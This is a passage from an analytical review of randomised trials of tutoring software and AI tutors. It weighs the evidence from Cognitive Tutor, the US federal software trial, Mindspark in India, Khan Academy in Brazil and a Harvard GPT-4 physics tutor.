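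If schools had improved by using the product as designed, the records should show more mastery in the second year, and probably more hours, but they show less of both. The evidence is also against the alternative explanation, that teachers improved the course by overriding the software. Israni and colleagues compared students whom teachers had moved with similar students who were not moved, and estimated that being moved probably lowered final scores, by amounts that varied widely between classrooms. The comparison was not randomized, but the finding held up fairly well when the researchers allowed for unmeasured differences.

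The better second-year results have other possible explanations, none of which requires schools to have followed the instructions more closely. Teachers may have got better at the three lessons a week away from the computer, which the records do not cover. They may have aimed the software at the students who would gain most, as Israni and colleagues suggest. The first year may also have been unusually bad because teachers were struggling with a new textbook and a new computer room at once, in which case the second year showed the ordinary effect of the course.

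The records are inconclusive because they come from a minority of the schools that used the tutor, and the two years involved different students. Still, they are evidence against a simple rule that more hours or stricter adherence will produce a larger benefit. An earlier analysis by Sales and Pane suggested that the students most likely to master their sections may have gained less from the course than other students.

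### Fifty evaluations and two kinds of test

Kulik and Fletcher started with about 550 reports on intelligent tutoring systems and kept the 50 that met their standards. The systems taught subjects from third-grade subtraction to computer programming, in schools, universities and the armed forces. Students with the tutor did better in 46 of the 50 studies. The median effect was 0.66 SD, enough to move a student from the 50th to the 75th percentile. That is larger than the average effect of human tutoring in most reviews.

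The effects differed sharply by type of test:

| Type of test | Studies | Average effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 38 | 0.73 |
| Both | 3 | 0.45 |
| Standardised | 9 | 0.13 |

Kulik and Fletcher calculated these averages after replacing the most extreme results with less extreme values. The gap between local and standardised tests also appeared when the same students took both, as in Pittsburgh. In a later study of seventh-grade pre-algebra, the effect of Cognitive Tutor was 0.71 SD on a local test and 0.18 SD on multiple-choice questions from published examinations. This gap explains why reviewers had disagreed so strongly about the product, since the enthusiastic early reviews relied entirely on local tests and the later, disappointing ones on standardised tests.

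Kulik and Fletcher think that both kinds of test give important information, and that the evidence will be conclusive only when both are used more widely. They put the gap down mainly to how well each test matched the teaching. Cognitive Tutor was built to teach students to solve problems in several steps, while a multiple-choice test of the whole mathematics curriculum mostly asks them to recognise the right answer. On this view, the tutor taught what it was designed to teach, but the standardised tests were a poor measure of it. *The Effect of an Intelligent Tutor on Performance on Specific Posttest Problems*, by Sales, Prihar, Pane and a colleague, provides some evidence that the match matters. It estimated the effect of Cognitive Tutor separately for each question on a test and found that the effect varied from one question to another.

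They also argue that a tutor's effect depends on how well it is implemented. Four studies reported results for both a well-run and a badly run version of the same tutor, and the median effect was 0.44 SD for the well-run versions and −0.01 SD for the badly run ones. In one study, technical faults made students wait up to a minute for the tutor to reply, and the effect was 0.01 SD. The next day, with the faults repaired, it was 0.31 SD. At the US Naval Academy, the effect of a physics tutor on the hour-long examinations rose from 0.21 SD in its first year to 0.57 SD in later years, after the developers had fixed bugs and added problems.

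Local tests may overstate a tutor's benefit. A test written around a program's own objectives is likely to use the problem types, layout and vocabulary that its students have practised for months, while the comparison students first meet them in the examination. Kulik and Fletcher excluded studies whose tests reused questions from the lessons, which removes the worst cases, but familiarity with the format can still help students.

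Kulik and Fletcher left out results from badly run versions, which also favours the tutors. Their list therefore includes the geometry tutor at 0.96 SD, with the experienced teacher, and the repaired system at 0.31 SD. For the RAND trial they entered only the second-year figure of 0.20 SD and left out the first year's −0.06. This is reasonable if the aim is to find out what a tutor can do when it works properly. But a school has to go through the first year, and some schools will have inexperienced teachers and slow computers, so the benefit a school can expect is lower.

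Test type is also hard to separate from trial size. Standardised tests appear mostly in large trials of Cognitive Tutor in school mathematics, while local tests appear mostly in small studies, many of them at universities. The average effect was 0.78 SD in studies with up to 80 students and 0.30 SD in those with more than 250. Kulik and Fletcher found that size no longer mattered when they compared only studies with the same type of test, which supports their emphasis on test type. But the standardised group had only nine studies, so they could easily have missed a real difference.

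The best evidence that a tutor can teach skills that matter outside its own exercises comes from the US Navy's Digital Tutor, which was funded by the defence research agency DARPA and trained recruits to maintain computer networks. After 16 weeks, its 12 students were on average 3.18 SD ahead of 12 others who had spent 35 weeks in an ordinary classroom course. The tests were local, but a third party wrote them, and they included repairing faults that real users had reported. An earlier trial with 40 recruits found an effect of 1.97 SD. Both trials were small, and they involved adults training full time for a specific job, so the tests closely matched the purpose of the course. School algebra has no such obvious final task, so people can disagree about which test to trust.

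Sceptics and enthusiasts disagree less about the effects of tutoring systems on school mathematics than they appear to. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper pooled 26 reports on school mathematics and found average effects between 0.01 and 0.09 SD when they compared tutoring systems with ordinary lessons. Kulik and Fletcher reasonably object that this review included drill programs that are not intelligent tutors, as well as studies whose groups differed widely at the start. But their own average for the eight school mathematics studies that used only standardised tests is 0.10 SD. On either review's evidence, a school that will be judged on a state examination should expect an effect of roughly that size.

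### Later trials in American schools

*Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?* (Leite, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers only randomised experiments in American schools, published between 2011 and 2021, in which the comparison students had ordinary lessons. It includes 18 studies of 11 systems, with 77 effects averaging 0.27 SD.

The gap between the tests is smaller but remains, as the effect was 0.20 SD on standardised tests and 0.48 SD on researcher-written tests. The 0.48 SD estimate comes from only 16 effects and is too uncertain to rule out zero. Students tested straight after the programme were 0.46 SD ahead, while those tested at the end of the school year were 0.16 SD ahead.

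The average effect of 0.20 SD on standardised tests is larger than Kulik and Fletcher's 0.13, but it mostly reflects gains in reading. Half of the 77 effects come from a single program, the Intelligent Tutoring System for the Structure Strategy, which teaches children to follow how a text is organised and notice the words that signal its structure. Its average effect was 0.47 SD, falling from 0.75 SD immediately after the lessons to a still substantial 0.34 SD at the end of the school year. These results come from five studies published over ten years.

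The two widely sold mathematics programs in the review are harder to judge. ALEKS, which schools often use as a supplement, had an effect of 0.01 SD. MATHia, the current version of Carnegie Learning's software, had an effect of 0.54 SD, but that estimate comes from a single dissertation and its wide margin of error includes zero. Leite and colleagues suggest that MATHia may do better because schools build it into their lessons and train teachers to use it. With so little evidence, the difference could also be due to chance.

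Only eight of the 18 studies reported how many students dropped out of each group, so readers can't check the other ten for the problem that distorted the TICCIT results. Only 15 of the 77 effects came from studies of more than six months, which are closest to how a school would use a tutor. Those 15 effects averaged 0.11 SD, with a range of uncertainty from −0.08 to 0.30.

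## The US government's trial of reading and mathematics software

By 2002 American schools were buying a lot of teaching software, often with federal money. The government's main grant programme for school technology was worth $700 million a year before Congress began to cut it, according to Government Executive's *Missing the Mark* (2007). The 2002 No Child Left Behind Act required the Department of Education to use control groups to test whether technology raised achievement.

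The evidence before the trial was favourable but weak. *Effectiveness of Reading and Mathematics Software Products* (Dynarski, Agodini and colleagues, 2007), the report to Congress on the trial's first-year results, described a review of 195 studies, of which only 31 met minimum standards. Those 31 had average effects of 0.35 SD in reading and 0.45 SD in mathematics, roughly four times Kraft's median.

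### Choosing the products and the schools

In September 2003 the Department and its contractor, Mathematica Policy Research, invited developers to submit products and received 160. Mathematica's staff picked 40 for review by two panels of outside experts, one for reading and one for mathematics. The panels considered whether there was evidence that a product worked, whether it could run on a national scale, and whether the company could train enough teachers. The Department chose 16 of the products they recommended, and 12 of those had won or been nominated for awards. Officials knew that choosing products this way made the trial more likely to find a benefit, but they did not want to spend the money on products with no evidence that they worked.

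The trial covered reading in first grade (ages six to seven) and fourth grade (nine to ten), mathematics in sixth grade (eleven to twelve), and algebra, which most American pupils take at about fourteen. Congress had asked whether technology worked, not which product was best, so the plan was to publish only the average effect for each of these four groups. This required fewer schools than testing each product separately, and the developers volunteered on the understanding that only averages would be published.

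The team recruited 132 schools in 33 districts, favouring poor areas and schools that did not already use similar software. Developers had nominated about 85 per cent of the districts the team contacted. Within each school, the team randomly assigned volunteer teachers to use a product or to teach as usual. It later dropped 98 of the 526 teachers assigned, mostly because they had changed grade or school or left teaching. The remaining 428 taught 9,458 pupils, who took standardised tests in the autumn and again in the spring.

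The trial was closer to an effectiveness trial than an efficacy trial. The companies gave teachers about a day of training and then offered help lines and visits, and teachers could use the software as little as they liked. But the teachers had all volunteered, and the study paid them to attend the training and bought computers and other equipment where schools lacked them, so conditions were better than they would have been in an ordinary district.

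### No measurable gain in the first year

| Group | Pupils | Score with software | Score without | Smallest effect the trial could reliably detect (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-grade reading | 2,619 | 50.2 | 49.5 | 0.09 |
| Fourth-grade reading | 2,265 | 42.1 | 41.7 | 0.09 |
| Sixth-grade mathematics | 3,136 | 52.2 | 50.8 | 0.13 |
| Algebra | 1,404 | 37.3% | 38.1% | 0.12 |

The first three groups' scores are on a scale from 1 to 99, with a national average of 50 and a standard deviation (SD) of about 21. Algebra scores are the percentage of correct answers. Pupils with software scored about 0.03 and 0.02 SD higher than those without it in the two reading groups and 0.07 SD higher in sixth-grade mathematics, but slightly lower in algebra. Chance could easily explain all four differences. (The pupils in the table add up to 9,424 because the two federal reports give slightly different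 totals.)

As the last column shows, the reading groups were large enough to detect an effect of about 0.10 SD, Kraft's median, but the mathematics trial could have missed an effect that size.

Teachers still liked the products. Depending on the grade, 88 to 92 per cent said they would use them again, even though many had lost some confidence in their training. In first grade, 95 per cent felt prepared when the training ended, but 60 per cent did by the first classroom visit. Observers in first grade saw individual work in 84 per cent of their observations of classes using software, against 40 per cent in the comparison classes. Teachers could see their pupils working quietly at their own level, but could not see that pupils in the comparison classes were learning just as much. PLATO's users had been similarly enthusiastic about a system that did not raise scores.

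When the Department released the results in April 2007, software companies, their trade association and several researchers immediately objected that the averages hid the good products, that pupils had barely used the software, and that the teachers were new to it. By then the team had collected a second year of data that bore on all three objections.

### Did the averages hide good products?

Trotter (2007) reported in *Major Study on Software Stirs Debate* that the companies complained that the government would not publish results for each product, even though some had done better than others in their group. An industry executive wrote to Education Week (2007) that it was "simply ridiculous" to include a proven program such as Cognitive Tutor in the mix. The companies had accepted group averages when they signed up, but their objection is reasonable because schools buy one product rather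 than an average of five.

The team changed its plan and asked the developers to let it publish results for individual products. Campuzano, Dynarski and colleagues (2009) published them in a second report. The second year was smaller, with 10 products, 176 teachers and 3,280 pupils, because the team dropped products that only a few schools had used. Campuzano and colleagues combined data from both years to estimate each product's effect.

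The table converts the estimates for the eight products tested on the 1-to-99 scale into national standard deviations (SD). The range is the 95 per cent confidence interval, which covers the effects reasonably compatible with the data.

| Product | Grade and subject | Effect (SD) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larson Pre-Algebra | Sixth, mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.27 |
| LeapTrack | Fourth, reading | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |
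| Destination Reading | First, reading | 0.09 | −0.07 to 0.26 |
| PLATO Focus | First, reading | 0.02 | −0.11 to 0.16 |
| Waterford Early Reading | First, reading | 0.02 | −0.12 to 0.16 |
| Headsprout | First, reading | 0.01 | −0.09 to 0.12 |
| Academy of Reading | Fourth, reading | −0.01 | −0.11 to 0.09 |
| PLATO Achieve Now | Sixth, mathematics | −0.03 | −0.17 to 0.11 |

The two algebra products, Larson Algebra and Cognitive Tutor, had slightly negative effects that were not statistically significant. Of the ten products, only LeapTrack had a significant effect.

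So the averages had not hidden a large effect for any of these ten products. The largest estimates were close to Kraft's median, and most were near zero. But some products never had this test, including Read 180, which was in the first-year fourth-grade group. Its maker was Scholastic, whose head of research was among the critics.

An average can also hide differences between classrooms. In one district, first-grade effects ranged from nearly −0.50 SD in one school to almost 0.75 SD in another, although much of that spread is due to chance because each school had only a few teachers. Taylor (2018), in *New Technology and Teacher Productivity*, found a more systematic pattern in a series of field experiments. Mathematics software raised scores in weaker teachers' classes and lowered them in stronger teachers' classes, which cut the variance in teachers' results by a quarter. If something similar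 happened in the federal trial, an average near zero could combine real gains in some classes with real losses in others.

### Did pupils use the software too little?

In every group, the software took up only about a tenth of class time on the subject. Margaret Honey, a researcher who had advised on the trial's design, told Trotter that she was "baffled" that anyone expected such brief use to have a major effect. Mark Dynarski, who led the study, replied that the amount of use reflected teachers' professional judgement.

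A rough calculation supports Honey. Suppose a ten-year-old's entire yearly gain, about 0.40 SD, came from lessons, and software that taught twice as fast as the teacher replaced a tenth of them. Pupils would then gain an extra 0.04 SD, less than half the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect in any of the four groups.

Using software for a tenth of lesson time can help pupils more if it adds to ordinary teaching. First-graders in the federal trial used the software for about 29 hours in the year, almost the same as the Los Angeles pupils of the 1970s, whose reading scores rose by an estimated 0.23 SD a year. The Los Angeles pupils had extra practice in their subject. In the federal trial, first-grade teachers with software did not spend significantly more time on reading than the comparison teachers. Fourth-grade teachers with software spent about an hour a week more on reading,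 but their pupils scored no higher.

The first-year results gave the critics some support. In fourth grade, an extra 17 hours of reported use was associated with an effect about 0.10 SD larger, though the other three groups showed no similar pattern. Teachers also chose how much to use the software, and some may have used it more because they could see it was helping.

In the second year, average use changed in every group, in different directions.

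| Group | Minutes logged, first year | Minutes logged, second year | Change in the software's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-grade reading | 2,556 | 1,182 | Not significant |
| Fourth-grade reading | 720 | 936 | Not significant |
| Sixth-grade mathematics | 852 | 678 | Significantly worse |
| Algebra | 1,308 | 1,452 | Significantly better |

The results for the two mathematics groups fit the idea that more use brings more benefit, but those for the reading groups do not. Use fell by more than half in first grade and rose by 30 per cent in fourth grade, but the effect did not change significantly in either. Overall, Campuzano and colleagues found no significant relationship between changes in use and changes in effect. SRI International, Mathematica's partner, had studied how schools put the products into practice. In *Implementing Reading and Mathematics Software*, Means, Murphy and colleagues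 (2006) concluded that the trial cast doubt on the assumption that more use produces more learning, at least for this kind of software and for standardised tests.

The second year therefore weakens the objection but does not rule it out. No group came close to heavy use, so the trial did not test what would happen if pupils used the products as much as their makers recommended. For sixth-grade mathematics, the makers recommended between two and nearly four hours a week, but pupils logged about 17 hours in the whole first year. Teachers reported about 51 hours, so a school that relies on teachers' estimates may greatly overestimate how much pupils use a product.

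### Were the teachers too new to it?

The trade association argued in a statement quoted in THE Journal's *DOE Software Study* (2007) that the first year was too early to judge, because teachers need time to get used to a new tool. The RAND trial of Cognitive Tutor later gave this argument some support, since the software's benefit appeared only in the second year.

Campuzano and colleagues tested whether the software had a larger effect once teachers knew it, using the 115 teachers (27 per cent of the original group) who stayed for both years and had new pupils in the second. In algebra the effect was larger, and Viadero (2009), in *Reading, Math Software Found to Have Little Effect on Scores*, put the gain for pupils of second-year teachers at about the size of LeapTrack's. In sixth-grade mathematics the effect was negative in the first year and significantly more negative in the second.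 In reading, teachers' experience with the software made no significant difference.

Of the four remaining tests, one supports the argument, one contradicts it and two are inconclusive. The samples were small, averaging fewer than 30 teachers per group, including both those with software and those without. They may also have been unusual. In the full first-year sample, sixth-graders with software scored slightly higher than those without, but among the teachers who stayed, the software's effect was already negative that year. The team did not visit classrooms in the second year, so nobody knows whether the algebra teachers used the software differently or why sixth-grade results fell.

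Critics could still say that a year was too short or a day of training too little. In a 2007 joint statement, school-technology groups pointed to eMINTS, a programme that gave teachers more than 200 hours of training and whose pupils scored 10 to 20 percentage points higher than comparison pupils. It is reasonable to think that more training would help, but buying 200 hours of training is very different from buying a software licence, and the training may have produced most of the gain.

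### What the trial can say about one product

LeapTrack is the obvious candidate for a school looking for a proven product, but its significant positive result could be due to chance. If none of the ten products had any effect, there would still be a 22 per cent chance that at least one would show such a result. The What Works Clearinghouse (2017) reviewed the LeapTrack results, which came from 19 schools in four districts, and gave the study its highest rating for design. It also noted that the effect was not significant in the second-year classrooms alone, though an effect of this size would have been hard to detect in that smaller group. LeapTrack cost about $154 a pupil each year, including training and materials. Unusually for software, it had pupils work through cards and books, often with a handheld device.

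The trial's results are not enough to rank the products either. Larson Pre-Algebra had a larger estimated effect than LeapTrack but a wider range of uncertainty, so only LeapTrack's effect was statistically significant. Districts also chose which products to try, so a product may look better because the districts that chose it differed in ways the team could not measure. Few schools tried each product. The What Works Clearinghouse counted nine schools in four districts using Cognitive Tutor (2016 review) and 13 schools in three districts using PLATO Achieve Now (2010 review).

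For six of the eight products, the top of the range in the table is below 0.20 SD, Kraft's threshold for a large effect. Large effects for those six are therefore unlikely in schools like these, with teachers in their first or second year of use. The ranges for Destination Reading and Larson Pre-Algebra include both a large gain and a small loss.

Dynarski told Viadero that the results would not dissuade a school that already had the computers and wanted one of these products, but would support the doubts of a school that was short of money and sceptical of software. When critics suggested that the trial had missed real gains, he answered, "I'm not sure that the right answer isn't zero."

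## Mindspark in India, from after-school centres to public schools

Mindspark, a software program, did very well in a small trial in Delhi and was later used in government schools in the Indian state of Rajasthan. Those schools gave it at least a quarter of their mathematics and Hindi time, and after 18 months their pupils were about 0.2 SD ahead of pupils in similar schools without it. In the federal trial, pupils spent only about a tenth of their lesson time in a subject on software, and it did not raise their scores. Mindspark is the best-documented case in which a substantial benefit continued when a program moved from an efficacy trial to ordinary schools.

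### Placing each child

Indian schools usually move children up a grade every year whether or not they have learned the previous year's material. Muralidharan and Singh (2025), in *Adapting for scale*, found that the average eighth-grader in the Rajasthan schools did mathematics at a fourth-grade level. Eighth-graders ranged from second-grade to eighth-grade level, and teachers generally taught them all from the same textbook.

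Mindspark, a product of the Indian testing company Educational Initiatives, sets the level of a child's first exercises with a diagnostic test rather than by official grade. Each question depends on the answers so far, so the adaptive test can place a child anywhere on a scale that covers many grades. The exercises get harder as the child progresses. An eighth-grader who works at fourth-grade level starts with fourth-grade arithmetic, and the child at the next computer may be solving equations.

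### The Delhi centres

*Disrupting Education?* (Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian, 2019) reports the first trial, which used a lottery to divide 619 children into two groups. The children, mostly in grades six to nine, had expressed interest in the programme. The 314 winners got free access to Mindspark and small-group teaching immediately, and the others got the same offer when the study ended (Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian, *In Delhi Experiment, Software Sparks Success*, 2019). The winners went to after-school centres that existed only to run the programme.

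After four and a half months, the winners were 0.37 SD ahead in mathematics and 0.23 SD ahead in Hindi. These figures average over all winners, regardless of how much they attended. The estimated effect of attending for 90 days was 0.60 SD in mathematics and 0.39 SD in Hindi. Together, these estimates imply that the average winner attended for a little over 50 days.

The mathematics gain is nearly twice Kraft's threshold for a large effect, but the conditions were very favourable. The children had volunteered, and the appendices to Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian (2017), *Disrupting Education?*, show that they had scored higher than their schoolmates the year before. The centres had their own staff. The sessions came on top of school, so the trial measured the combined effect of the software, the small-group teaching and the extra hours. The programme cost about $180 per pupil a year.

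### Redesigning the programme for schools

Muralidharan and Singh did not think the Delhi model could be scaled up, because it was expensive and relied on separate centres and on children who had chosen to come. Most poor children were in government schools, so the programme had to work there. They worked with Educational Initiatives and the Rajasthan government to adapt it, keeping the software but changing nearly everything else about the programme.

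| | Delhi centres | Rajasthan schools |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 314 who had asked to join | About 6,500, everyone in grades one to eight |
| Time | After school, on top of lessons | Six periods a week, in place of lessons |
| Staff | The centres' own | Regular teachers and a paid lab assistant |
| Computers | One per child | Shared by two children where necessary |
| Cost per pupil | $180 a year | $41 in the first year, $37 in the second |

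Each school got a room of laptops with extra batteries for power cuts. Every class had three lab periods a week for mathematics and three for Hindi, each lasting 35 to 40 minutes. In grades one to five, lab periods replaced about a quarter of ordinary lessons in the two subjects. In grades six to eight, about half of the lab time replaced other subjects and remedial classes.

The lab assistant, a local person paid about $150 a month, kept the laptops running and helped children log in but did not teach. The regular teachers were supposed to come to the lab with their classes, answer questions and keep everyone working. The designers worried that teachers would resist a program that took over their lessons, so they presented it as help with classes of very mixed ability. They also gave teachers a screen showing each child's progress, and later added printed worksheets at the teachers' request.

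Schools with too few laptops paired children of the same sex who had similar diagnostic scores, though some children sat with their friends instead. Each child had headphones, and the two were supposed to agree on an answer before entering it.

### The trial in 80 schools

The researchers sorted 80 schools in four districts into pairs of similar size and randomly chose one school in each pair to get Mindspark. They tested pupils in October 2017, before the programme began, and near the end of each school year. The tests were on paper so that children used to computers would have no advantage. The questions came from outside sources, without any input from Educational Initiatives, and ranged from very basic skills to roughly the level of the child's grade.

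After 18 months, pupils in the Mindspark schools were 0.22 SD ahead in mathematics and 0.20 SD ahead in Hindi. Pupils in the comparison schools gained 0.47 SD and 0.31 SD over the same period, so Mindspark raised gains by about half in mathematics and about two-thirds in Hindi. Children with low starting scores gained about as much as those with high ones. The researchers could retest only about two-thirds of the pupils at the end of each year, but the share was almost the same in both groups.

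These conditions were much closer to ordinary use than those in Delhi, but still somewhat better than ordinary. Educational Initiatives picked schools with room for a lab, all of a type that is larger and better equipped than the usual village primary school. A grant paid for the laptops, and the programme's staff stayed in touch with head teachers throughout. The trial falls between an efficacy trial and an effectiveness trial by the American funders' definitions.

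### No gain on school exams

The researchers found no significant effect on pupils' official exam results in either subject in grades five and eight, the only grades with common exams across schools. Most of the estimates were slightly negative.

Muralidharan and Singh's explanation is that the exams cover the work of the child's official grade, while Mindspark taught the work the child was ready for. The software's records support this. In the second year, more than 97 per cent of the mathematics questions that eighth-graders saw came from lower grades, as did about 80 per cent of those that fifth-graders saw. The lab periods had also taken time from lessons on the exam syllabus, so it is somewhat reassuring that results did not clearly fall.

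In Delhi, too, Mindspark had no overall effect on school mathematics exam scores, but the strongest third of pupils, whose exercises were closer to their grade level, did score higher. The Rajasthan trial found no such pattern.

In earlier cases, a gain on a local test often shrank on a broader one. Here the researchers wrote the test but did not fit it to the software, and its breadth is a reason to trust the result. However, the test included many easy questions, on which a program that teaches basic skills would show its benefit. Those questions are the right measure for a child who cannot subtract, but a family whose child needs a good mark in the eighth-grade exam has less to gain, at least in the first 18 months. Teachers seem to have understood this. After two years, 99 per cent of those surveyed found Mindspark useful, but only 32 per cent said it helped pupils do well in exams.

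### Comparing the two trials

Gains per month make the Rajasthan programme look far weaker than the one in Delhi.

| Trial and length | Mathematics (SD) | Hindi (SD) | Mathematics per month (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi, 4.5 months | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.082 |
| Rajasthan, 4 to 5 months | 0.15 | 0.11 | about 0.033 |
| Rajasthan, 18 months | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.012 |

The monthly gain in mathematics was nearly seven times as large in the short Delhi trial as in the 18-month Rajasthan trial. Much of that difference comes from the trials' different lengths. Over about the same length of time, the monthly gain was roughly two and a half times as large in Delhi as in Rajasthan.

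Long trials have lower monthly gains partly because pupils forget. Muralidharan and Singh estimate that about 60 to 70 per cent of an advantage in test scores lasts into the next year. If 65 per cent of the first year's 0.15 SD gain lasted, 0.10 SD was left. The second year added an estimated 0.14 SD, for a total of 0.24 SD, close to the measured 0.22 SD. Because the second year's teaching also had to make up for what pupils forgot, dividing the total gain by 18 months understates the second year's effect.

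The rest of the gap could come from hours of use. In the second year in Rajasthan, the average pupil in the usage analysis spent about 32 hours on mathematics in Mindspark and 27 on Hindi. Ten hours of mathematics was associated with a gain of 0.07 SD. In Delhi, each day of attendance added about 0.007 SD in mathematics and 0.004 SD in Hindi. That is roughly the gain associated with an hour and a half of Mindspark in Rajasthan, split between the two subjects. If a visit to a Delhi centre lasted about that long, which is plausible for a session with two subjects and small-group teaching, the gain per hour was much the same in both places, and Delhi's children did many more hours each month.

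Delhi's hourly figure is more reliable than Rajasthan's because it comes from the lottery. Rajasthan's comes from comparing children who used Mindspark more with classmates who used it less, after adjusting for the previous year's scores. Keener children may both log more hours and learn more anyway. The comparison also leaves out any learning lost from missed lessons, because classmates missed the same ones. At 0.07 SD per ten hours, 32 hours should produce a gain of 0.22 SD in a year, but the Mindspark schools' lead grew by only about 0.14 SD. The 0.08 SD difference may be what pupils would have learned in the lessons that the lab replaced, or the hourly figure may be too high.

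Rajasthan's programme was still more cost-effective than Delhi's. In its first few months, it produced about half the effect at less than a quarter of the cost per pupil.

### How much was the software?

The Mindspark schools gave more total time to mathematics and Hindi, about 25 per cent more in grades six to eight, so some of the gain could have come from extra practice. But when the researchers compared only those grades in which a Mindspark school and its partner had scheduled the same total time, the effects barely changed, at 0.21 SD in mathematics and 0.18 SD in Hindi. On average, then, students learned more from an hour in the lab than from the hour of ordinary teaching it replaced.

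Weaker pupils gained most on the easy questions, and in mathematics the stronger pupils gained most on the hard ones, as one would expect if each child was working at the right level. This also means that the benefit depends on how badly ordinary lessons fit the pupils, so software that finds each child's level has less to add where most children can follow the textbook.

Richard Clark would attribute the gains to the teaching method rather than to the computer that delivered it. Muralidharan and Singh note that the effects they found were similar to those of an earlier Indian programme in which community volunteers gave remedial teaching for two years. They doubt that volunteers could do the same in grades six to eight, where the subject matter is harder and the spread of ability wider. No group in the trial got exercises at the right level without a computer, so the trial cannot separate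 the effect of the method from that of the computer.

### The third year: fewer assistants

The lab assistants were the largest running cost, and the funders and the government wanted to spend less on them. From July 2019 each assistant looked after three or four schools. Use quickly fell to about half the previous year's level. The programme's staff saw the drop in the software's session logs and worked with schools to reverse it. By November use was back to normal, but the total for the year was about 15 per cent lower.

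The yearly effect fell from 0.14 to 0.10 SD in mathematics and from 0.12 to 0.07 SD in Hindi, though chance could explain both falls. The new staffing was not assigned at random, so these estimates rely on adjusting for earlier scores. The gain per ten hours of use stayed at 0.07 SD in mathematics and rose from 0.06 to 0.08 SD in Hindi. Muralidharan and Singh conclude that the programme lost some of its effect because children used it less, and that each hour of use was as effective as before.

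Their figures only partly support this explanation. Among the pupils analysed, time on mathematics fell by about two hours, which at 0.07 SD per ten hours accounts for less than half of the drop in effect. Time on Hindi fell by about five hours, enough to explain most of the drop in effect there. Because the estimates are so uncertain, the figures are compatible with their account but do not confirm it.

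Observers who visited labs late that year found the assistant present 30 per cent of the time and the teacher about half the time. Even so, three-quarters of the children were working actively. Another 11 per cent were guessing or clicking at random, and their minutes still counted as use.

Muralidharan and Singh recommend hours of use as an inexpensive way to check whether a large programme is working as intended. This measure revealed the 2019 slump months before a test could have. But in the American trials of Cognitive Tutor and the federal products, hours of use did not reliably predict the benefit. Hours may be a better guide in Rajasthan because the timetable fixed when classes used Mindspark and the software chose the work, so teachers had less influence over how well it was used. The measure can also lose its value once officials judge schools by it, because a child can be logged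 in without learning anything.

Hours of use matter more now that the programme has grown. In 2024–25 Mindspark was running in 2,217 government schools in 13 Indian states, with more than 266,000 pupils, and some recent versions have one assistant for every eight schools. Muralidharan and Singh report no test scores from this expansion. Their trial tested the programme with one assistant in every school, and its results suggest that the programme achieves less with fewer assistants unless somebody monitors the logs.

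### Khan Academy in Brazil

A similar experiment in Brazil found no benefit. Ferman, Finamor and Lima (2019), in *Are Public Schools in Developing Countries Ready to Integrate EdTech*, studied 157 schools in five cities that replaced one of their five or six weekly mathematics lessons with Khan Academy in the computer room. Every school got the programme, but a lottery decided which grade received it, so fifth- and ninth-graders in some schools served as the comparison group for those in others. The Lemann Foundation, a Brazilian education charity, trained the teachers for a day, gave extra computers to schools that had very few, and visited each school five times.

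On the national exam, pupils who used Khan Academy scored 0.02 SD below the others, with an uncertainty range of −0.06 to 0.03. This range rules out even a gain as small as Kraft's median. Their attitudes to mathematics improved slightly, by 0.06 SD.

Fifth-graders used Khan Academy for only about nine hours before the exam in schools with a poor internet connection and shared computers, and for about 16 hours in schools with neither problem. Even if an hour of Khan Academy had taught as much as an hour of Mindspark in Rajasthan, nine hours would have added only about 0.06 SD, before subtracting what the children would have learned in the lessons they missed. Any remaining gain would probably have been too small for the trial to detect.

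The programmes also differed in what they taught. Brazilian teachers picked topics from the year's syllabus, and the software adapted the exercises within them, whereas Mindspark took children back to whatever they had not yet learned, often material from several school years earlier. Foundation staff also judged that the Brazilian programme was running inadequately on 31 per cent of their visits, mostly because of the internet connection.

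The number of computers also seems to have mattered. The estimated effect for fifth-graders was 0.13 SD in schools with one computer per child and −0.08 SD in schools where children shared. Ferman and colleagues call this only suggestive, because they had not planned the comparison in advance and schools with enough computers may differ in other ways. In Brazil, children who shared a computer took turns, so each spent half the lesson on other mathematics work away from the screen. In Rajasthan, two children who shared a laptop worked on it together for the whole period.

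## Short trials with large gains: a Harvard physics tutor and a supervised maths tutor in England

Mindspark worked mainly by finding exercises at each child's level. An AI tutor can also discuss a student's answer with them, and two short trials suggested that such conversations help students learn a good deal more. One took place at Harvard University in the autumn of 2023, the other in five English secondary schools in the summer of 2025. Both teams assigned students at random and compared the AI with good human teaching. The English team has since run a larger trial with a standardised test, which shows how much of the early result held up.

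### Two physics lessons at Harvard

Harvard's introductory course Physical Sciences 2 uses active learning, in which students work on problems together in class, get feedback from the instructor, and hear the explanation after they have tried. *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI tutor, PS2 Pal, that taught the same material to students at home.

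PS2 Pal ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, which would normally solve a problem if a student asked. The team instructed it to keep replies short, take one step at a time and encourage students to try before it revealed an answer. Because GPT-4 made mistakes in physics, the instructors also supplied a worked solution to every question. According to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, students using the tutor worked through the same activities as the class, and Kestin gave the tutor the feedback notes he planned to use in the classroom.

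The trial was a crossover, so all 194 students experienced both conditions. The team split the class at random into two halves. In the first week, one half learned about surface tension from the tutor while the other went to class. The next week they swapped, and the topic was fluid flow. Because each half had one turn with the tutor, an unusually strong or weak half could not skew the overall result.

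Students took a short test before and after each lesson. The median score was 2.75 points beforehand, 4.5 after a lesson with the tutor and 3.5 after a class. The claim that learning more than doubled is based on the resulting gains of 1.75 and 0.75 points. The team estimated the difference at between 0.73 and 1.3 SD, at least three times Kraft's threshold for a large effect. Students also spent less time with the tutor, a median of 49 minutes against 60 for the class, and reported feeling more engaged and motivated when they used it.

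Describing a one-point difference as "double" is fragile, because a median a quarter of a point higher after class would have lowered the ratio from 2.3 to 1.75. The medians also come from 142 tests after the tutor and 174 after the class. These numbers would be equal in a complete crossover, so some results are missing, more of them from the tutored side. If the missing students were the ones who put off a session at home, the tutor's lead is somewhat too large, though only a very lopsided loss would produce the whole difference.

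### A strong comparison, and a short one

The Harvard result is more impressive because the tutor's advantage is hard to attribute to a weak comparison class. The teachers had refined the course over many years, and Miller told the Harvard Gazette (2024) that it was already "very, very well taught".

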